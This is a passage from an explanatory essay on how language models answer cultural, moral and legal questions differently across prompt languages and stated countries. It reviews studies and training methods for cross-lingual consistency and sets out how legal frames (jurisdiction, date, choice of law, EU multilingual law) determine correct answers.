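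Both Chinese and American models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap in similarity was 0.30, even though each group was compared with answers in its own language. A matching language raised similarity by only 0.042 and a matching nationality by 0.038. On a questionnaire about moral values, the gains were 0.017 and 0.014. When both language and nationality matched, the gains roughly added up, but the total was still small.

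Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's survey to six models. They summed the distances between each model's scores and a country's on six dimensions, then compared the totals over all models. Compared with an English prompt that named no country, asking in Chinese brought the models 15.2% closer to China's scores, and naming China in English brought them 29.8% closer. Doing both brought them about 21.5% closer, less than naming the country in English alone.

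GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 met the study's looser standard for closeness to China, an average distance of at most 20 points per dimension. GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models never did, so newer models' answers weren't always easier to shift. GPT-4.1's answers were closest to China's when it was asked in Chinese with no country named, and naming China moved them further away.

These percentages are less reliable than they appear. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn explain that Hofstede's published country scores include undisclosed constants, so absolute scores can't be compared. Luther and Brown chose their own constants, and different ones could have made a prompt look more or less effective.

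Both studies found that models lean towards American values wherever the models were developed, and that neither prompting in Chinese nor assigning a Chinese identity reliably removes this lean. Haslett and colleagues found that prompt language and stated nationality had about equally weak effects, whereas Luther and Brown found that naming the country in an English prompt had a much larger effect than changing the prompt language, as did Bulté and Rigouts Terryn across eleven countries.

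### Results from newer models

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the personal advice that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, ageing parents and a mistaken manager. Some prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India", in English or the local language, and others did not. Two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (strongly group-oriented) to 5 (strongly individual-oriented).

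In the local language, advice averaged 3.94 when the prompt named no country and 3.74 when it named one. English prompts that named the country averaged 3.71, so language made almost no difference overall once the country was known. But with the country named, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more group-oriented in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. The difference for GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant. Treating the local-language answer as more authentic would therefore require explaining why two models change in opposite directions.

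Naming the country in prompts already written in the local language lowered the score by 0.53 for Mexico and 0.45 for China but by only 0.02 for Russia, and it slightly raised the scores for Brazil and Germany. Each of these averages is based on 30 pieces of advice, so the differences between countries are uncertain.

Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values. This figure depends on a questionable scale. Some national survey averages are exactly 1 or 5, which on the scale as described would require everyone surveyed in a country to give the same extreme answer. The comparisons between prompts don't depend on that scale, because they use only the advice's scores.

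Naming the country seems to work better for legal questions. In the *CrossLex* test, leading models answered nearly all questions about a single named jurisdiction correctly, though the test left out many hard ones. A model can recall the definite text of a statute, but when asked for the norms of India it has to decide whose norms to describe. Results for simple facts fall in between. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that even accurate models sometimes gave the American answer when the prompt named another country.

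### Stereotypes as a side effect

Models can also fail by relying too heavily on a stated country and giving stereotyped answers. In the survey experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to imagine an ideal job as a Dutch person and chose organising bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Llama sometimes began its answers with "Comrade" when responding as a Russian.

Veselovsky and colleagues measured this effect in stories. They wrote 24 story prompts, translated them, generated 30 stories from each, with and without the name of the country, and computed how similar the stories were to one another. Naming the country raised the average similarity in all five models reported, for example from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2 model. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, a difference about the size of the measurement error. An AI judge also rated the stories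 as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country.

Similar stories reduce variety, and the stereotypes they share also cause a problem for comparing verdicts, because they raise within-frame agreement. If a model stereotypes all Japanese people as deferring to their elders, it may give the same wrong verdict about Japanese norms in every language. Jeripity Venkata suspects something like this for Japan, the only country for which the advice was more group-oriented than the survey answers, but that comparison uses the doubtful scale.

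Stereotypes can also tie separate values together. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three open models along one of two cultural dimensions at a time. Moving a model along one dimension also shifted it along the other, whether they used prompts, changes to the model's internal activations or both. The same dimensions are correlated among people, so the link isn't simply an error. But a country can combine values that rarely go together elsewhere, and a model that relies on the common pattern would miss that.

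Veselovsky and colleagues got less stereotyped and more varied stories by leaving the country out of the prompt and adding a direction for local culture to the model's internal activations. Outside checkers of commercial models usually can't access those activations, but they can word the prompt's cultural frame more narrowly. For example, "under the inheritance customs of this community" is less likely to elicit stereotypes such as windmills than "answer as a Dutch person".

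### Testing whether the stated country took effect

A checker could ask a sample of questions with known local answers in both English and the local language, with and without naming the country. If the local answer appears only when the prompt names the country, naming it works as intended. If naming the country produces the local answer in English but not in the local language, the model has the information but doesn't use it when the prompt is in the local language. Failure in all four versions suggests that the model lacks the information or that naming the country isn't enough to override its default answer.

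Counting how often the answer changes is not enough. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) defines a score for this, the probability that an answer changes when the prompt adds a cultural cue:

$$D(B) = \Pr(y^{B}_{\text{cue}} \neq y^{B}_{\text{neutral}}).$$

Here $B$ is a culture and $y$ the model's answer. A low score may mean that the model's default already fits the culture, but a model that ignores the cue also scores low. Gemini 3.1's score for Brazil was the lowest of all the cultures with a direct cue ("I am from Brazil") and the highest with an indirect one (Brazilian details in the conversation). The scores for single cultures are imprecise, so these rankings may not hold up, but they are a reason not to infer a model's response to one kind of cue from its response to the other.

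Direct questions may also overstate how well a model reflects a country in other tasks. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), eight models reflected a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly but favoured men when they generated media in local languages. On the study's scale, the average shift towards men was 0.72 points (95% interval 0.34 to 1.10), and it reached 1.36 in Hindi. English prompts that named the country understated the shift. A check meant to protect people who write in Hindi therefore has to include Hindi prompts, even though English may give the best match on survey questions. Some of those Hindi prompts should ask the model to write or advise as it would for a real user.

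## Training for agreement with and without a stated frame

Deciding which answers count as errors matters more in training than in checking, because a checker can just report a difference between languages, while training a model to remove it changes the answers that everyone gets. In the invented vote on the duty to rescue, which named no country, the answer was "yes" in four languages and "no" in English. Training the model to follow that majority would teach it to answer "yes" in English too, which is wrong for a reader in England.

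### Gains on universal questions, losses on local ones

Several training methods try to make a model process a sentence and its translation the same way, so that a fact it learned in English is also available in Korean. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested how three such methods, and a fourth that needs no training, affect a model's responses to questions whose answers vary by culture. They used a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and six languages: Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

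Their two measures compare accuracy before and after alignment:

$$\text{transfer} = A_{\text{universal}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{universal}}^{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{localization} = A_{\text{local}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{local}}^{\text{before}}.$$

The universal questions come from Global MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions. The local ones come from BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge such as common snacks for preschool children. Han and colleagues removed the country from each BLEnD question and accepted the answer for one country per language, for example Greece for Greek and Algeria for Arabic. Averaged over the six languages, the changes in percentage points were:

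| Method | What it does | Transfer | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual instruction tuning | trains on English instructions and replies translated into every language | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| MidAlign | also pulls the internal activations for translated sentences together in a middle layer | +2.3 | −2.7 |
| CLO | trains the model to prefer replies in the language of the question | +1.9 | −3.4 |
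| English steering | shifts activations towards English while the model answers | +0.3 | −0.6 |

Accuracy on local questions fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of method and language and stayed the same in the other. The largest drop was in Arabic after CLO, from 38.9% to 31.7%.

All three training methods used English replies translated into the other languages, which may itself have taught the models to answer Korean questions as an American would. When a question offered an answer from the US or the UK, the models chose it more often as training went on.

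These figures measure how well a model guesses a country from the prompt language. For a question in Spanish, only the answer for Spain counts as correct, so a model that answers for Mexico is marked wrong. If the prompt named the country, the model wouldn't need to guess, and the losses might be smaller.

Han and colleagues' remedy works on the model's internal activations. They compute one direction from the average difference between English questions and their translations, and another from the average difference between questions with and without a country:

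$$v_{\text{English}} = \overline{h(\text{English}) - h(\text{translation})}, \qquad v_{\text{local}} = \overline{h(\text{country named}) - h(\text{country removed})}.$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations in one layer, and the bar for an average over 100 questions. While the model answers, the researchers add twice the English direction at layer 20 of 48 and twice the local direction at layer 28. In the shallower layers the two directions are nearly parallel, so adding one interferes with the other. Around layer 28 they are close to perpendicular. The combined steering gave these accuracies:

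| Model | Universal, without steering | Universal, with steering | Local, without steering | Local, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 58.9% | 59.4% | 47.6% | 55.4% |
| Instruction tuning | 59.7% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 54.4% |
| CLO | 60.8% | 61.0% | 44.3% | 50.9% |

With steering, the CLO model beats the original, unsteered model on both kinds of question, but it is still 4.5 points worse on local questions than the unaligned model with the same steering. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment irretrievably destroys some cultural nuance. The result shows only that this kind of steering doesn't restore that nuance. Putting the country back into the question would test the conclusion more directly.

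Nearly all of the improvement on local questions comes from the local direction. Adding it alone at layer 28 raised the unaligned model's score to 55.3%, almost the same as adding both directions. The local direction represents the difference that naming a country makes, so this result is indirect evidence that the model has local knowledge that a stated frame could bring out.

### Rewarding the majority answer

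*CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own votes and compares answers directly. The model answers each multiple-choice question three times in each of three languages (English, Chinese and French), with written reasoning. The method treats the most common of the nine answers as preferred and rejects any reply with a different answer. It then translates the preferred reply into the language of the rejected one, so that each pair is in a single language.

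The pairs feed into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on preferences. For a question $x$ with preferred reply $y^+$ and rejected reply $y^-$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the model before training, $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were at the start. Nothing in it depends on whether the preferred reply is true.

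Wang, Fan and colleagues apply the method only to questions they consider independent of culture, drawn from medical exams and a common-sense test called X-CSQA. On X-CSQA, accuracy rose in all six languages tested for both a Llama and a Mistral model. Consistency, by the paper's measure, rose from 57.7% to 61.1% for Llama and from 50.5% to 57.3% for Mistral.

The majority answers were often wrong, but keeping only the pairs with a correct majority answer brought no clear improvement. Wang, Fan and colleagues suggest that a wrong majority answer can still come with better reasoning. For example, one question asks what a farmer who raises good chickens isn't ready to "move up" to. The majority answer was a rooster when the correct answer was a cow, but its explanation was right that the next step should be harder.

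That argument is less reassuring for law. A well-reasoned explanation of the French duty to rescue doesn't help someone asking about England, and training on it would make the mistake of applying French law there more persuasive.

Later tests of CALM were less favourable. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to general knowledge questions in twelve languages. Across five models, CALM raised consistency by 0.3 to 4.2 points. English accuracy didn't improve in any of them, and accuracy in the other languages improved in only one.

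Liu and colleagues suggest that languages in which most of the models guess at random, such as Swahili and Yoruba, corrupt the vote. Those two languages can't explain the result here, because this experiment excluded them, but weak answers in some of the remaining languages could have had the same effect.

Their own method, direct consistency optimisation, raised consistency by 2.7 to 10.6 points in the same five models, and accuracy rose in all of them. It replaces the vote with a combination of probabilities. For a question $x$ and answer $y$ with translations $x'$ and $y'$, it trains the model towards

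$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\pi_0(y'\mid x')^{w}.$$

The exponent $w$ sets how much the other language counts. If $w$ is 1 in both directions and translation is perfect, both languages end up with the same probabilities.

Suppose a question about the duty to rescue names no country, and a model answers it "yes" with probability 0.8 in German and 0.1 in English. The product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "yes" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "no", so after this training the model would answer "yes" 31% of the time in either language. For German speakers in Germany, where "yes" is correct, the share of right answers would fall from 80% to 31%.

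If both prompts name Germany, the same formula works well because both prompts concern the same law. If the probability of "yes" is 0.8 in German and 0.6 in English, the combined probability is 0.86, higher than in either language alone.

Developers can also give one language more weight than another. For English and Swahili, equal weights raised Swahili accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered English accuracy by 4.8 points. When English had much more weight, Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points and English accuracy held steady. Favoring English is sensible for general knowledge, but on a legal question that doesn't name a country, it would lead Swahili answers to assume American law, as many English answers do.

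Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures, and they call for further work on telling those differences from errors. Their formula does not distinguish the two, so developers have to do so when they choose the prompts.

### C-3PO: a fixed user and eight languages

In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen train on a vote over languages for the cultural questions that CALM leaves out. They define inconsistency for a user whose identity stays the same. A model $M$ is inconsistent if, for one persona $u$ and one question $x$, there are two languages $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ with

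$$M(u, x, \ell_1) \neq M(u, x, \ell_2).$$

The inequality refers to meaning, not wording. For example, a model might name Shakespeare when a British user asks in English about literature, and Cervantes when the same user asks in Spanish. The persona is an explicit frame because the prompt tells the model to answer by the norms and practices of a named country.

To measure agreement, Resck and colleagues adapt Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $n$ the number of languages and $n_{ij}$ the number of languages that give answer $j$ to question $i$. Then

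$$P_o = \frac{1}{Nn(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1), \qquad P_e = \sum_j\left(\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_{ij}\right)^{2}, \qquad \kappa_S = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the share of language pairs that match, averaged over all questions. For answers given under one frame, $P_o$ is the average within-frame agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model gives each answer overall. If a model answers "no" 90% of the time, $P_e$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An observed agreement of 0.90 then gives a $\kappa_S$ of only 0.44.

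The S stands for "singleton", because each invalid answer counts as its own category and never matches another answer. Refusals therefore lower the score, whereas dropping them, as the Swiss referendum study did, can raise it.

$\kappa_S$ needs many questions with varied answers. If the duty to rescue were the only question, five matching verdicts would make $P_e$ equal to 1, and the researchers set $\kappa_S$ to 0 in that case. Anyone checking a single question therefore has to use the share of matching pairs instead.

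The training questions come from BLEnD, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. GPT-5.2 removed the countries from the questions and translated the answer options. This produced 1,980 multiple-choice items from 393 underlying questions. A review of 240 sampled prompts found that 1.7% still pointed to a country and 7.1% had discrepancies in the translated options, so some of the disagreement may be due to translation.

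C-3PO skips a question if options tie for first place or if no option gets votes from more than one language. Otherwise, the option with the most votes becomes the preferred answer in all eight languages. If the model gave a different valid answer in a language, that answer becomes the rejected one for that language. If it gave the winning answer or an invalid one, the rejected answer is picked at random from the other options. C-3PO then trains the model with DPO on batches that contain the same question in all eight languages.

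Without further adjustment, most corrections would fall on the languages that most often lose the vote. The researchers therefore leave out some of the questions on which languages disagree, so that languages that rarely lose still get a fair share of the corrections. This worked well for Gemma, which received 162 to 206 corrections per language. Qwen's corrections remained uneven, with 281 in English and 502 in Greek.

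The test used 391 items from 79 underlying questions that the models had not trained on. The table gives results before and after training. Persona adherence is how often a model chose the option for the persona's country. Knowledge is accuracy on the original English BLEnD questions about the eight countries in the training data. These questions name the country.

| Model | $\kappa_S$, no persona | $\kappa_S$, with persona | Persona adherence | Knowledge |
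|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.324 → 0.409 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.424 → 0.473 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 0.618 → 0.664 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

The main result is a gain of 0.07 to 0.10 in $\kappa_S$ on prompts without a persona. On prompts that state a persona, as in the definition, the gain is 0.05 to 0.09. A single score has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

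Training improved agreement more than a stated persona did. In the untrained models, adding a persona to the prompt raised $\kappa_S$ by only 0.015 to 0.037, so stating the frame doesn't remove the influence of the prompt language. The improvement from training also carried over to questions without answer options, where $\kappa_S$ rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, 12 of them statistically significant.

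Persona adherence held up well in Qwen and fairly well in Gemma, but fell 6.8 points in Llama. A developer who looked only at $\kappa_S$ would have missed this drop, because a model can agree across languages while ignoring the user's country. Llama also lost 7.8 points on questions that name the country. Poorer guessing of the country could explain the losses Han and colleagues reported, but not this one, because the questions already named it. Training on prompts without a frame can therefore worsen answers to prompts that have one.

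### Where the persona is missing

C-3PO is tested with a stated persona, but its training targets come from majority votes on questions that include neither a persona nor a country. If the model answers "football" in six of eight languages when asked for the most popular sport, it learns to answer "football" in all eight. The vote pools prompts that may each have had a different implicit frame. Resck and colleagues write that adapting to the prompt language is often appropriate when the prompt includes no persona.

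The pooled vote somewhat favoured American answers. The option for the United States made up 17.3% of Gemma's training targets, compared with 13.6% of the untrained model's answers to the test questions. The trained model didn't learn this preference, and chose the American option 12.4% of the time. These results don't support the fear that a pooled vote makes every answer American.

The appendices compare several other ways to form the consensus, but none takes a separate vote for each persona. One requires at least five of the eight languages to agree, which left 14% to 33% of the training questions without a consensus, depending on the model, and lowered Gemma's agreement by 0.081.

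Another variant, called soft consensus, uses the probability that each language gives to the four options. If $p_\ell(j)$ is the probability of option $j$ in language $\ell$, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, the combined score of an option is

$$\bar{p}(j) = \frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell\, p_\ell(j)}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}, \qquad w_\ell = 1 - \frac{H(p_\ell)}{\log 4}.$$

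A language gets a weight of 1 if the model is certain of its answer in that language, and 0 if it guesses evenly among the four options. The full version also discards questions on which the top two options score within 0.15 of each other. When the model's answer in a language matches the consensus, the full version uses the model's second choice in that language as the rejected answer.

Soft consensus raised Llama's persona adherence to 48.2%, recovering three quarters of the loss. Its knowledge score rose to 67.9%, and its agreement did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that Llama's performance dropped because its answers depended most on the prompt language, so forcing them into one consensus disturbed more of its cultural knowledge. They didn't test the parts of the soft variant separately for this effect, so it isn't clear which part helped.

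Soft consensus still requires one answer across all languages without stating whom the answer is for. When this is unstated, a model's greater certainty in one language doesn't make its answer in that language a better guide. A model may be certain of one answer for Greece when asked in Greek and of a different answer for South Korea when asked in Korean, and then no weighting can produce an answer that suits users in both countries.

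Voting separately for each persona would avoid this conflict, but the vote could select the wrong country's answer. Before training, Llama chose the option for the persona's country only about half the time. If it gives the American answer to a Mexican persona in most languages, that answer will win the vote and training will reinforce it. Developers would need to compare some of the voted answers with known local ones before training on the rest.

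Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where an explicit persona defines the expected culture. They also advise developers to check, before releasing a model, which countries its answers match. If the first recommendation covers training prompts as well as later use, C-3PO's own training prompts don't meet it.

### English and the local language on questions about one country

*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) comes closer to training within a frame. Llama 3.1 8B wrote questions about a particular country's culture, then answered each one several times in English and in that country's main language. Both sets of answers therefore concern the same country, but the comparison covers only two languages at a time.

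They don't take a vote between the two languages. For each language $\lambda$, they measure how similar its $N$ answers are to one another:

$$C_\lambda = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(e(a_i^\lambda), e(a_j^\lambda)\big).$$

Here $e(a)$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of answer $a$, and the cosine is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same. The method treats the language with the higher score as the stronger one and translates its most typical answer into the other language as the training target. The model also writes a critique of one of its weaker answers and trains on the sequence of answer, critique and correction.

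On BLEnD questions about 16 countries and regions, the average score in English rose from 53.56 to 58.93, and scores improved in every region. This is a gain of 5.37 points, although the paper's text reports 5.03. The average for local languages rose only slightly, from 45.72 to 45.87.

Even that small rise comes from counting English as the local language of the UK and the US. Across the other 14 regions, the average local-language score fell from 40.7 to 40.5, with drops in nine regions. The gap between English and the local language grew there from 9.0 to 14.9 points. Answers about Ethiopia, for instance, improved in English but got slightly worse in Amharic.

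Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese to a lack of training data. This is plausible for Assam and West Java, which had one training example each. It doesn't explain the loss for China, which had 883 of the 5,007 cultural examples and whose score in Chinese still fell from 60.1 to 55.7.

The method assumes that a model often answers questions about a culture better in the local language than in English. Before training, the model scored higher in the local language for only three of the 14 regions (Spain, Mexico and South Korea), so part of the English gain must have another source. When the researchers picked the target answer at random instead of by consistency, the English score still rose to 55.9, which they attribute to the critiques. Choosing the answer from the more consistent language added about three more points in English and none in the local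 languages.

High similarity between answers can also mean that a model repeats a stereotype. If its English answers about Mexican weddings all describe a mariachi band while its Spanish answers vary by region, the training treats English as the stronger language and pushes the Spanish answers toward the stereotype.

General abilities declined a little, with accuracy on Global MMLU falling from 54.8% to 53.4%, while answers about particular countries improved in English. By contrast, the alignment methods that Han and colleagues tested improved answers to universal questions but worsened answers to local ones.

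### Comparing a pooled consensus with one for each frame

Results from the MAPLE models, which Mukherjee and colleagues trained on news articles labelled by place, more directly support stating the frame during training. The models switched their answers between countries slightly more often, and the three-billion-parameter version gained 5.1 points on NormAd, a test of judgments about social norms, and 13.5 points on BLEnD.

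Labels don't replace local text, however. When the researchers left out one continent's articles, the models predicted text from that continent less well, with or without labels. Stating a frame helps a model select from what it has learned, but it can't teach the model the law of a country that the training data hardly cover. MAPLE is also trained only on English and doesn't reward agreement between languages.

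None of these studies trains one copy of a model on a pooled consensus and another on a separate consensus for each frame, then tests both on legal or moral questions. That comparison matters most for locale-conditioned aggregation. On the duty to rescue, the first copy would learn to reject the English-language "no". The second would be trained to answer "no" to prompts about England, rejecting the French-language "yes", and to answer "yes" to prompts about Germany.

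For a fair comparison, both copies should train on the same number of pairs. A third copy could train on the same framed prompts, with each answer chosen from a random language instead of by vote. If it did as well as the second copy, the benefit would come from stating the frame in training, not from the vote.

The test should include prompts that name a frame, prompts that don't, and frames absent from training. Training on England and Germany should also improve answers about Québec if the model has learned to follow stated frames, but not if it has only memorised the answers for those two places.

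Yang and colleagues' questions on Chinese, Californian and German law could be a starting point, though leading models already answer nearly all of them correctly when the prompt names one jurisdiction. A weaker model or harder questions would leave more room for improvement. For moral questions, the correct answers would have to come from people who live in each culture, because the training rewards the model's answers for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are correct.

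It is essential to test on pairs of frames with different answers, because separate votes for each country can still produce the same target for all of them. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions when answering in Arabic and 46.5% when answering in English, although people in those countries differ. The model that was most consistent between English and local languages was among the weakest at matching the cultures.

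Separate votes may not be worth the effort. Qwen and Gemma kept most of their persona adherence after training on a pooled consensus, so for some models it may be enough for users to state the frame in their prompts. Llama got worse on questions that named the country, which suggests that other models need the frame in training too. All of these models are small or old by current standards, and multiple-choice questions about snacks and sports are a poor guide to results on statutes or moral disputes.

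## Legal questions: what the frame must state and what may still vary

Legal questions suit locale-conditioned aggregation better than questions about snacks, sports or moral disputes. Anyone can look up the rule in a named jurisdiction, and it doesn't change with the language of the question, so conflicting answers usually mean an error. This holds only if the prompt identifies the law precisely, and naming a country is often not enough.

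### What a legal frame contains

In the United States, state law governs accidents and most crimes. Vermont requires a bystander to help a stranger who faces grave physical harm, while New York and most other states impose no general duty to help. If a prompt asks whether this duty exists "under US law" without naming a state, a model can answer "no" in one language and "it depends on the state" in another without contradicting itself. An answer of "yes" would also be true of Vermont. Wang and Suresh labelled replies by country in their audit of which countries chatbots assume, so a reply with the right label could still describe the wrong state's law.

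Naming the state removes the ambiguity. It also allows a contrast test within one country, because the answer should differ between Vermont and New York. A model that treats "Vermont" as a synonym for "the United States" will probably answer "no" for both.

The date can matter as much as the place. *From Query to Counsel* (2026), which presents a system for legal consultations, gives an example from China, where drunk driving on its own became a crime only on 1 May 2011. A question about a driver stopped in April 2011 therefore has a different answer from one about a driver stopped a month later. The relevant date is usually when the act took place rather than when the question is asked, but a court may apply newer rules of procedure to an old case, so the prompt may need both dates.

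Models have trouble with changes in the law. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test on amendments to Chinese criminal law, in which leading models kept applying the old concepts. Its own test, on Taiwanese professional exams, found no such weakness, with about the same accuracy for every year from 2020 to 2024. But it may have missed questions on recent changes, because it excluded questions with several accepted answers, and Chen, Yeh and colleagues suspect that examiners avoid recently changed law or accept several answers on it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on Thai law over time in 17 legal fields.

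When a model repeats an outdated rule in every language, changing only the date in the prompt can expose the error if someone has looked up when the law changed.

The frame must also state which body of law the question concerns. In Québec, a bystander who ignores a drowning stranger breaches the provincial Charter but commits no crime, because Canadian criminal law is federal and the federal code contains no general duty to rescue. An AI asked "Is this illegal?" could therefore correctly answer "yes" in French and "no" in English. The more specific questions "Does the law require help?" and "Is failing to help a crime?" each have only one correct answer.

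Sometimes the frame must also name a court, because American federal appeals courts occasionally interpret the same federal statute in opposite ways. Each court's interpretation binds the lower courts in its region.

A usable prompt might read: "Under the law of Vermont in force on 1 March 2026, does a passer-by who ignores a drowning stranger commit an offence?" Not every question needs this much detail. A checker can leave out the court, for example, if every court in the jurisdiction would apply the same rule.

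### A holiday accident in France

Even a detailed frame may not settle which country's law governs. Suppose two strangers who both live in England are on holiday in France. One falls into a lake, and the other ignores the cries for help, although throwing a rope would be safe. The victim survives with injuries and sues in a French court.

Courts decide such cases with choice-of-law rules, which determine whose law governs a dispute linked to several countries. For most compensation claims after an accident, courts in nearly all EU countries use a regulation known as Rome II. Under it, they normally apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, but if both parties live in the same country, they apply that country's law. French criminal courts instead apply French criminal law to acts in France.

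| Proceedings in France | Victim's home | Law that applies | Duty to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | England or France | French | yes |
| Claim for compensation | France | French | yes |
| Claim for compensation | England | English | generally no |

The last row isn't quite certain. The court can choose another law if the case has a manifestly closer connection to another country, and it must take account of local rules of conduct when assessing the bystander's behaviour.

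A court can also refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with its own country's public policy, for example because the rule violates fundamental rights. This exception is for extreme cases, so a mere difference between English and French law isn't enough. Courts outside Europe use other choice-of-law rules, which also vary between American states, so the same accident could lead to a different result elsewhere.

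This makes the phrase "under French law" ambiguous for a checker. It could mean France's own rules on rescue, which impose a duty, or the decision of a French court, which might apply English law. Two answers could therefore differ without either one misstating the law of either country.

To test whether a model knows the French rule, the checker can tell it to apply French domestic law and ignore choice of law. To test the whole case, the checker should ask how a court in Strasbourg would decide, then record separate verdicts on which law applies and whether the bystander had a duty. If the German and Turkish answers differ, comparing their verdicts on which law applies shows whether the disagreement began there.

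### How courts reconcile one law in several languages

Courts already have to derive a single rule from texts in several languages. EU law is equally authentic in 24 languages, so no version is the original. Switzerland treats the German, French and Italian texts of its federal laws the same way, and *One Law, Many Languages* (2023) builds tests for language models from Swiss legal documents. Hong Kong also gives the Chinese and English texts of its laws equal status, as *TransLaw* (2025) notes.

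Few Europeans could rely on one common language instead. According to an analysis cited by the Court of Justice of the European Union, only about 13% of adults in the EU can communicate in English at a very high level.

The best-known judgment on comparing language versions is *CILFIT* (1982), which van der Jeught (2025) examines in detail in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*. The highest national courts must refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice. Italy's Court of Cassation asked whether this applied even when the answer was beyond doubt. The Court of Justice allowed two exceptions, for questions it had already answered and for provisions whose meaning leaves no reasonable doubt.

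The Court then made the second exception hard to use. It reasoned that because all versions are equally authentic, interpreting a provision "involves a comparison of the different language versions". A national judge may be misled even when the versions match perfectly, since EU law has its own terminology and a concept may mean something else in national law. A question about who counts as a worker can therefore have one answer under EU law and another under German law, even if both prompts are in German.

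In an earlier case, the language versions of a regulation diverged. Mr Van der Vecht worked for a Dutch company on a site in Belgium and travelled there by bus from lodgings on the Dutch side of the border. After a bus accident, a Dutch court had to decide whether Belgian or Dutch insurance law applied. The Dutch text of the regulation seemed to exclude him from Dutch insurance, because it referred to the company where workers "normally" do their work. The French text referred to the establishment to which a worker is normally attached, and the German and Italian texts were similar to the French.

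In 1967, the Court of Justice decided that a doubtful passage must not be read in isolation, and it followed the other three language versions. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had reached the same result by treating the French text as authoritative, because the drafting documents were in French. The Court didn't adopt that reasoning.

The Court does more than count language versions, as *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm* shows. In 1969, it had to interpret a decision that let people on welfare buy cheap butter with a coupon. According to a document published by CVCE, an archive on European integration, the German and Dutch texts required a coupon in the buyer's name, whereas the French text asked only for a "bon individualisé". The Italian text was like the French one, so a vote would have ended in a tie. The Court looked at the purpose of the decision and concluded that states didn't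 have to put names on the coupons.

A checker can use the same approach when answers about one law differ between languages. It can use the majority to choose which answers to read first, and the rule's purpose and context to help decide which answer is right. If only the Dutch answer differs, the error may be in the Dutch text of the law itself. Van der Jeught thinks that national judges, who mostly work in their own language, probably miss some divergences between language versions.

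Comparing versions can also improve understanding when there is no error to find. *Multilingualism and multijuralism assets of EU legislation and adjudication* describes "linguistic triangulation", in which a reader pins down the meaning of a law by comparing several equally authentic texts. This benefit doesn't fully carry over to a model's answers, because they lack the legal force of the official texts.

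Comparing all 24 language versions is a lot of work, so in *Consorzio* (2021) the Court of Justice accepted that national courts need not examine every one. They must still consider divergences they know about, especially those the parties point out. In *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*, Van der Jeught (2026) argues that individuals face a similar duty in practice, since they can't fully trust the version in their own language. In his earlier article, he calls it unfair that they bear the consequences when a court overrides that version.

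The language of a text does change the outcome in one situation, when a regulation has not yet been officially published in the state's language. After the Czech Republic joined the EU, a customs office fined the wine importer Skoma-Lux under a regulation that had not yet officially appeared in Czech. The Court of Justice ruled that states can't enforce a regulation against individuals before such publication, even if those individuals could have read it elsewhere. Answers should still match across prompt languages, because the regulation was unenforceable against the importer whether someone asks in Czech or in Spanish. But the prompt has to include the date and say whether the Czech text had been officially published.

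### When the law has no single answer

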